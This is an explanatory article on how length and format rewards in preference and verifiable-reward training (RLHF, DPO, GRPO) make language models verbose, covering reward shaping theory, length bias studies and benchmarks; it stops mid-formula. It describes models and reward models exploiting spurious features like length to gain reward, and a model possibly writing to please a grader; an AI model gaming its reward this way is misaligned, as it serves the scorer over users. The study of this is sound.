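# Length, format and style rewards in language model training and the dispositions they leave

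## How language models come to be rewarded for length and style

A language model is a program that continues text. The chat assistants that companies build on such models get much of their manner from rewards, which are scores that developers use in the later stages of training to make some answers more likely and others less. Some rewards depend on what the developers care about, such as whether a sum is right. Others depend on how an answer looks, such as its length or its use of lists, bold type or emojis. Developers sometimes reward appearance on purpose, and quite often they do so unintentionally. Models trained this way tend to write at length and format heavily, even when nobody asked for it.

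### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Because the model can pick the end token at any step, the length of an answer depends on the probability it gives that token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model can be treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, call such a rule a policy.

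A language model that has only been pretrained on web text is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model that was given a sentence to continue about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to unrelated text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, answered in two sentences.

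The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. The model already learns style here by imitation, so one trained on bulleted answers will write bulleted answers. But the training does not yet include a reward or any other signal that one answer is better than another.

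### Training on comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference training makes use of this. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks one. Developers then train a reward model on many such choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between those numbers and the judge's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a statistics paper of 1952:

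P(judge prefers a to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x, a) is the score that the reward model gives to a. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every answer's score changes nothing. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

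The reward model then stands in for the judge. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the following goal:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this line π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model that training started from, y is an answer drawn from π, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π₀, and β (beta) sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can narrow to a few high-scoring answers.

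For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It compares each answer's score with the score predicted by a second network, which is trained alongside the language model. The difference is called the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It clips its updates so that no token's probability changes very much at once.

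Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the objective above and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the policy. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y. The prompt-only term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. Developers then train directly on the pairs, raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO fits an implicit reward model, so a bias in the comparisons still affects the policy.

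### Training against a checker

A program can score some tasks without a judge, by comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer or by running code against tests. It returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training on these scores is called verifiable-reward training, and it now drives much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming.

Its best-known algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that needs less compute because it drops the second network. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If two of four answers are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained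 DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with 16 answers to each question.

The KL penalty matters less here because a checker stays accurate when the policy drifts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and leave the penalty out altogether. Lambert lists several other reasoning models whose developers did the same. DeepSeek kept the penalty at a strength of only 0.001 and replaced π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement. As a result, very little holds the writing style in place when the checker does not score it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of this work, describes R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read and prone to mixing English with Chinese.

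Companies now combine all these methods. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. They used nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A dozen different rewards may therefore have shaped a released model's style. To learn what a single reward does, researchers will usually have to train a model for the purpose and change only that reward.

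### Three routes to a reward for style

An auxiliary reward is a reward for some feature of an answer other than the quality that the training is meant to improve. Which rewards count as auxiliary depends on what one means by quality, and people disagree about that. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Lambert compares a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a version that has headings and numbered steps, and he calls the formatted one richer. The clearest cases are therefore those where quality is equal. A length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the quality is the same, and a format bias is a preference for lists, bold text and similar formatting even when the content is the same.

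Language models most often come to be rewarded for length and style through comparisons between answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) traces the problem to human raters, who disproportionately favour longer outputs. Singhal and colleagues found a slight preference for longer answers in all three preference datasets they studied, only one of which used human labels. Even a slight preference is enough to reward a policy for writing more. Suppose that judges compare answers about houseplants and pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. To fit these choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model must score the longer answer about 0.4 higher. A policy trained against that model can then gain this advantage on every houseplant question by writing more.

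The reward model has no good way to avoid this because many different scoring rules fit the same set of choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one in such data. If thorough answers are usually long, a rule that scores thoroughness and a rule that scores length will favor the same answer in most pairs. To address this problem, DeepSeek evened out the lengths of winning and losing answers across the 66,000 pairs used to train its helpfulness reward model, although another language model judged those pairs.

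Developers also reward style explicitly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward for putting the reasoning between two set tags, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. Lambert names other models trained with a similar bonus, and he reports that INTELLECT-2 was trained with a small length penalty throughout. Format rewards usually have a practical purpose, since a checker has to find the answer in order to grade it.

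Even so, a small bonus can have a large effect on training. A developer might give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for putting the answer in a box. If the model writes four wrong answers to a hard question and boxes two of them, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.1, and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.1. The boxed answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as right and wrong answers get when half the answers in a group are right. On questions that the model always gets wrong, it can learn only from the box, and the bonus's small size does not reduce its effect.

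The remaining route is the way the training code averages over tokens, which can favour length without a judge or a bonus. Each token of an answer contributes a small push to the update, and the code has to combine these pushes into one number. Standard GRPO first averages within each answer, dividing by the answer's length. Suppose two answers to a geometry question are equally wrong, each with an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000. After the division, each token in the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.001, so the long answer is discouraged a tenth as strongly per token. When both answers are correct, the same arithmetic favours the short one.

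Dividing by length acts on the policy like an auxiliary reward that favours long wrong answers and short right ones, although it is not strictly a reward, since the checker still returns 1 or 0 regardless of length. Liu and colleagues derive the correct update, which does not include the division. They also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found the division in all of them, although the PPO formula does not contain it. It seems to have been unintentional. They guess that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where all texts fill a window of fixed length and dividing by that length does no harm. By November 2026 the flaw was covered in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, which explains how length dilutes the penalty for a wrong answer.

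Two variants of GRPO address this problem. DAPO pools all the tokens in a batch and divides by their total number, and Dr. GRPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, divides by a constant. In a small demonstration by Lambert with answers of four and seven tokens, averaging within each answer gives each token a weight of 0.25 in the shorter answer and 0.14 in the longer one, while both variants give every token the same weight. He warns that the balance between short and long answers can flip when the code sums gradients over several small batches before updating the model.

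The averaging probably explains part of the observed length, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with GRPO, which uses the averaging, and with Dr. GRPO, which removes it. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, which suggests that some of the growth comes from reasoning that improves the reward. After the gains slowed, answers kept growing only under GRPO, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained under GRPO's averaging. This is consistent with the averaging lengthening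 wrong answers, but hard questions also tend to produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong.

However a model came to be rewarded for length and style, the scoring ends when training does. After release, its weights stay fixed, no reward model grades its text, and no checker rewards a boxed answer. It may still write six paragraphs and a bulleted list in reply to a question that needed one line. The disposition behind this could take several forms. The model may pursue long answers for their own sake, or as a means to something else, such as a good mark from whoever is judging. Long answers may be a habit that certain prompts set off. Or there may be nothing more to say than that long answers are now more probable than they were. These descriptions lead to different expectations about what the model will do when someone asks it to be brief, gives it an unfamiliar task, or penalizes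 length.

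## Why an added length or format reward changes which answer is best

Some added rewards help a system learn faster without changing which behaviour is best, but bonuses for length or formatting usually do change it. Reinforcement learning researchers worked out this distinction on problems such as steering a simulated bicycle, long before anyone trained chat assistants.

### Added rewards that cancel

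Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a simulated cyclist to show how a bonus for progress goes wrong. The cyclist has to reach a goal several steps away, losing 1 point per step and earning 100 at the goal. A beginner who moves at random may take a long time to find the goal, so the developer adds 3 points for every step towards it. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. A cyclist who keeps doing this will eventually collect more points than the goal gives. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

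The developer can repair the bonus by also charging 3 points for every step away from the goal. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the developer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this repair, which researchers call potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state a number Φ (phi), the state's potential. For the cyclist a state is a position on the road, and for a language model it is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. On top of its ordinary reward, each move then earns

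F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Take an episode of three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. After discounting, the added rewards are:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first move adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts. That leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), and in a longer episode the intermediate terms cancel in the same way. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every route from the same start receives that amount, so no route gains an advantage over another. Klassen's proof also covers decisions in the middle of an episode. From any state s, shaping lowers the expected return of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s),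 so the actions keep their ranking.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy score highest, unless the developer knows something more about the task that rules this out.

The potential of a final state must be 0, because no later step subtracts it from the total. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and one with no reward. If the first has a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, the totals become 110 and 1,000, so the ending with no reward scores higher. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be 0 where a time limit cuts an episode short. For a language model,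 every finished answer is a different ending, so there are many endings where a nonzero potential could change which answer is best.

### Why a length bonus does not cancel

Suppose a developer adds a reward of 0.001 per token. Until the end token, this matches potential-based shaping without discounting, where the potential Φ is 0.001 times the number of tokens so far. At the end token, shaping would return Φ to 0, which would subtract 0.1 from the reward for a 100-token answer and 0.3 from the reward for a 300-token answer, so neither would gain anything overall. An ordinary length bonus doesn't subtract anything at the end, so the short answer keeps its 0.1 and the long one keeps its 0.3.

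Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn of the same effect in grid worlds, small simulated mazes where an agent fetches keys and opens doors. A bonus given at every step can favour longer routes or delay finishing. They say a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate in this way but can still change which route is best. A format reward is closer to the one-time bonus, since a model usually receives it once per answer. In one of their mazes, agents trained with bonuses that a language model had written in a single attempt succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents with no bonus, although results varied widely between runs.

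Developers can use information about length without changing which answer is best. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much of an answer is still to come, and they propose using its estimate as a potential. A token that brought the expected end nearer would tend to receive a small reward, and one that delayed it a small penalty, but the discounted sum would be the same for every answer to a given prompt. This holds only if the estimator stays fixed during training, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a language model this way. They contrast this method with the common practice of subtracting a fixed amount per token from the final reward, which does change what the model is optimised for.

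### A single answer to a single prompt

Developers often score only the finished answer. The episode then has one move, from the prompt x to the answer y, and since the finished answer has a potential of 0, the shaping formula reduces to F = −Φ(x). Lamparth and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping in this setting is equivalent to adding an amount that depends only on the prompt. A developer can add 0.3 to the score of every answer to a question about cacti without changing which answer is best, but adding 0.3 to the long answers and 0.1 to the short ones could change it.

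The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, from which DPO starts, shows how much such a bonus matters:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π* is the best policy, π₀ is the starting model and R is the total reward, including any bonus. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that, at the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. The objective's derivatives with respect to each answer's probability must therefore be equal, which gives log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + R(x, y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the formula. Training thus multiplies each of the starting model's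 probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, which the paper calls exponential tilting.

A bonus f(x) that depends only on the prompt multiplies both the numerator of every answer's probability and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so it cancels, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. No other kind of bonus cancels, because the probabilities stay the same only if exp(bonus/β) is the same for every answer the starting model could give. GRPO removes a prompt-only bonus even earlier, when it subtracts the group's average reward.

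All this assumes that the model cannot influence which prompts it receives. In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a bonus for certain prompts could reward answers that lead to those prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how often to water a cactus, and the model can give one of two answers. The short one has 100 tokens and a quality of 1.0. The long one has 300 tokens, is slightly repetitive and has a quality of 0.9. The starting model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.

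If the reward is quality alone, the numerators in the tilting formula are:

- short answer: 0.5 × exp(1.0/0.1) = 0.5 × 22,026 = 11,013
- long answer: 0.5 × exp(0.9/0.1) = 0.5 × 8,103 = 4,052

The long answer's probability is 4,052 / (11,013 + 4,052), or about 27%. Now the developer adds 0.1 per 100 tokens. The short answer's total rises to 1.1 and the long one's to 1.2:

- short answer: 0.5 × exp(1.1/0.1) = 0.5 × 59,874 = 29,937
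- long answer: 0.5 × exp(1.2/0.1) = 0.5 × 162,755 = 81,377

The long answer's probability is now 81,377 / (29,937 + 81,377), or about 73%. If the developer instead adds 0.3 to every answer to this prompt, the totals are 1.3 and 1.2. Both numerators grow by a factor of about 20, so the long answer's probability stays at 27%.

| Reward | Total, short answer | Total, long answer | Probability of long answer | Average length | Average quality |
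|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 27% | 154 tokens | 0.97 |
| Quality + 0.1 per 100 tokens | 1.1 | 1.2 | 73% | 246 tokens | 0.93 |
| Quality + 0.3 for any answer | 1.3 | 1.2 | 27% | 154 tokens | 0.97 |

The length bonus gives the long answer 0.2 more reward than the short one. This multiplies the long answer's odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, whatever the two answers' qualities and starting probabilities. A bonus of 0.2 for using a bulleted list would have the same effect on a pair of answers if only one had a list. But if every answer the model could give already had a list, they would all get the same bonus and it would change nothing.

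A bonus can matter even if it is too small to change which answer scores highest. At 0.04 per 100 tokens, the short answer still leads by 1.04 to 1.02, but the long answer's probability rises from 27% to 45%. The KL penalty makes the best policy a mixture of answers, and their probabilities depend on the gap between the scores as well as on which is higher. For the same reason, multiplying every reward by a positive number has an effect here, although it is harmless in the setting of Ng and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues note that it amounts to changing β. Doubling both qualities, with no bonus, would lower the long answer's probability from 27% to 12%.

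The effect of the length bonus therefore depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the bonus raises the probability of the long answer only from 45% to 55%. With β at 0.01, the policy goes from almost never giving the long answer to almost always giving it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as β approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already give.

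### From the best policy to a trained model

With the length bonus, the policy that picks the long answer 73% of the time scores highest on the developer's objective, although its answers are worse on average. More successful training would not remove the extra length, because the optimal policy includes it.

Real training only approximates that optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that algorithms such as PPO and GRPO often optimise substitutes for the exact objective. GRPO, for example, divides by answer length. The path of training can also matter, even when an added reward cancels perfectly. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with each square's true value under the best policy as the potential. Agents whose value estimates started at 1 or −1 still had not converged after 100,000 training steps, while those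 that started at 0 or 0.01 learned the route. Language model training also stops after a limited number of steps, so a shaping reward that leaves the optimum unchanged could still affect the trained model's style.

A model's long answers may also come from the starting model, π₀. If π₀ had given the long cactus answer 90% of the time, the model would still have given it 77% of the time after training on quality alone. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers earn the same reward, as correct answers often do in verifiable-reward training, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in π₀. Long answers are therefore weak evidence of a length reward unless researchers can compare the trained model with π₀.

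None of this shows whether a trained model wants to write long answers, because the best policy π* is only a set of probabilities. A program that stored both cactus answers and chose between them with a weighted random draw would match it perfectly, and nobody would think the program wanted anything. A neural network could match it by giving the end token a low probability early in an answer, or by predicting what a grader would score highly and writing that. All of these would earn the same average reward on the cactus question, so we could not use the reward to tell them apart.

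They could still behave differently on prompts that never came up in training, such as a request to answer the cactus question in five words. Rafailov and colleagues allow any policy in their derivation and find the best probabilities for each prompt separately, so their result doesn't constrain what the model does with prompts outside training. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one will usually affect its answers to others, but the formula can't be used to predict how.

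## Length bias in models trained on preferences

In the cactus example, the developer wrote the length bonus into the reward. When the reward is learned from comparisons, researchers must then work out whether it favours length and how much of the policy's improvement comes from that. In experiments from 2023, the effect was very large. Some recent reward models have the opposite problem.

### Longer answers and better answers

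Length bias is a preference between equally good answers based on their length, so a judge who picks five useful steps for repotting a cactus over a single step isn't biased. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, distinguishes length bias from verbosity bias, a preference for needless detail or repetition. It also counts a preference for shorter answers as length bias if quality doesn't explain it.

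Quality is hard to hold fixed, and a simple correlation can mislead. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) gives an example from reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. A small Qwen3 model's longer traces were less often correct (correlation −0.25) because they tended to come from its harder attempts. Among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully the model wrote it out, length made almost no difference to accuracy.

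### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues carried out the founding study of length in preference training. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness:

- WebGPT has about 20,000 comparisons, made by human raters, of answers to general questions.
- Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the better one.
- RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, so nobody had to judge them.

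A reward model was fitted to each of three datasets and used with PPO to train a Llama-7B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The average reward also rose. To estimate how much of the rise came from length, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If training had only moved answers from the 100-token band to the 220-token band, where scores were already higher, the overall reward would have risen but the average within each band would have stayed the same. The average gain within bands, weighted by the number of answers in each, therefore estimates the improvement that is not due to length. It made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

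These shares are rough. On WebGPT, answers became so much longer after training that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, although the total gain was also much smaller. On Stack, the starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to gain from length. The method also counts the reward for anything that tends to come with length, such as any extra useful facts in longer answers, as a gain from length.

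### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The formula rewards length only up to the target. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1 and one of 230 scores 0.53.

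A panel of 12 automated judges built on OpenAI's models compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts for each dataset. A win rate of 50% means a policy is no better than the starting model. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest as a further comparison.

| Dataset | Starting model | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
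|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens, 58% wins | 118 tokens, 56% wins | 141 tokens, 48% wins |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens, 58% wins | 252 tokens, 59% wins | 249 tokens, 57% wins |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens, 63% wins | 98 tokens, 64% wins | 117 tokens, 52% wins |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models, even though those were fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues note that the judges may themselves favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote answers just 18 tokens longer than the starting model's and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers had 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training on length must have changed something about the answers besides their length.

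Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty leads the length-only policy to write more descriptively, because reaching the target length with repetitive padding would be improbable under the starting model and so incur a large penalty. When they removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of the time. Removing it made almost no difference on Stack. If they are right, a policy can learn to write fuller answers from a reward that only counts tokens, so one can't tell what a policy has learned from its reward formula alone.

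### Why balancing the data didn't always help

Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice only 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet when Singhal and colleagues compared the reward models' scores for eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The correlation was strongest for WebGPT even though its data favored longer answers the least.

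An obvious remedy is to balance the data. For pairs in which the winner was, say, 20 tokens longer, they discarded examples until there were as many pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter. The results differed by dataset:

- On WebGPT the correlation fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.
- On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 62%. A policy trained against this reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, at 148 tokens, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time.
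- On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

To see why a bias could survive balancing, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The researchers interpret this to mean that the reward models struggled to learn deeper features of a good answer and relied on a small set of easy examples in which length gave the right result.

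The bias also depends on what the judges were asked to value. Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to judgements of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, possibly because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training a language model with this reward did not lengthen its answers.

### The same effect in DPO

Other groups soon reported similar results. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and found that scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounding factor that a reward model can learn more easily than the qualities people want.

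DPO lengthens answers too. In Singhal and colleagues' work, it raised the average length of WebGPT answers from 100 to 164 tokens. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) was the first study dedicated to the effect. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the 75.7 of the rejected ones. The models that Park and colleagues trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as either. Answers were longest when β was small, as expected from the tilting formula. Park and colleagues describe the lengthening as extrapolation beyond the training data. In the data, slightly longer answers tend to be preferred to slightly shorter ones, and few examples show where extra length stops helping.

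Developers still run into this problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO, designed to teach models new facts, that made a model markedly more verbose. On one test, 14% of answers ran until they hit the length limit. The model typically gave its answer near the beginning and then kept repeating an explanatory sentence. The paper attributes this to the extrapolation that Park and colleagues found.

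The length imbalance in preference data can also be far larger than it was in 2023. One easy way to build pairs is to take a strong model's answer as the winner and a weaker model's as the loser. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines such pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families. The winner was longer in 81% to 87% of them, so a model could identify most winners by counting characters. In a set for the Olmo 2 model, the winner was longer in only 55% of pairs.

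### Recent reward models mark down padding

Developers responded by curating their preference data and correcting their reward models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues removed the length-related part of 33 reward models' scores in 2024, which raised the average result on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, by 3.11 points. The models' bias toward length had therefore been making them less accurate on average.

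*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models still had a length bias. It used school mathematics questions, because a solution can be made longer while its answer stays correct. For each question, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words by adding explanation and context. Five reward models compared the incorrect solution with either the original correct solution or the longer version. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases.

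| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The 2023 OpenAssistant model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. It did well when the correct solution was verbose, apparently because that solution was longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection, since developers had trained these models on data curated to remove the preference for length.

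Padding a school mathematics solution to almost three times its length arguably makes it worse. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model may favor brevity, but think it should not score a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong one is shorter. The 8-billion-parameter model that rewrote the solutions may also have introduced mistakes, which would justify lower scores for the verbose versions.

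The newer models' scores still rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the successor to the earlier test, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, against 0.61 for the older model. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, so they include any tendency for harder or more detailed requests to receive both longer answers and higher scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation, ignoring its direction, was only 0.10. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72 for answers to the same prompt. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a gap that large suggests real progress.

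### How far chatbots overshoot

A reward model's bias may not reach the chatbot that people use. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured chatbots directly in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, using a benchmark called YapBench. Its 304 prompts each need only a very short answer. Some are factual questions, some ask for a single line of code, and some are so unclear that the model should just ask what the user means. For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?", that answer is "George Orwell", which is 13 characters long.

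A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that minimum, or zero if there are none. Borisov and colleagues take the median in each of the three categories and average the medians. They tested 76 models, all available by the end of December 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's chat model from 2023, had the best score, 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 scored 87, Claude Opus 4.5 97, Gemini 3 Pro 226 and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, 1,427. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro added a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter's size.

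Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Developers also seem able to change the behaviour quickly. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 were the two wordiest models in the ranking, but GLM-4.7 was the fourth least wordy, with a score of 66.

The same model could be concise on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 typically wrote 8.5 extra characters on factual questions and 272.5 on unclear prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast typically wrote 263 extra characters on factual questions and 27 on unclear prompts. A uniform tendency to write more would not produce this pattern.

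YapBench does not show how much of the extra text comes from preference training, because Borisov and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with their base models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through preference training, yet it was the briefest. The evidence for code is limited too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review from October, finds that language models often write longer programs than a task needs. It names preference training as a plausible cause but notes that the studies behind this explanation did not look at code quality.

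### Correcting evaluations for length

Many developers measure progress with language models as judges, so a judge with a length bias can make a wordier model look like a better one. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while telling it to give as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

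Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model beats reference) = logistic(model term + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + instruction term)

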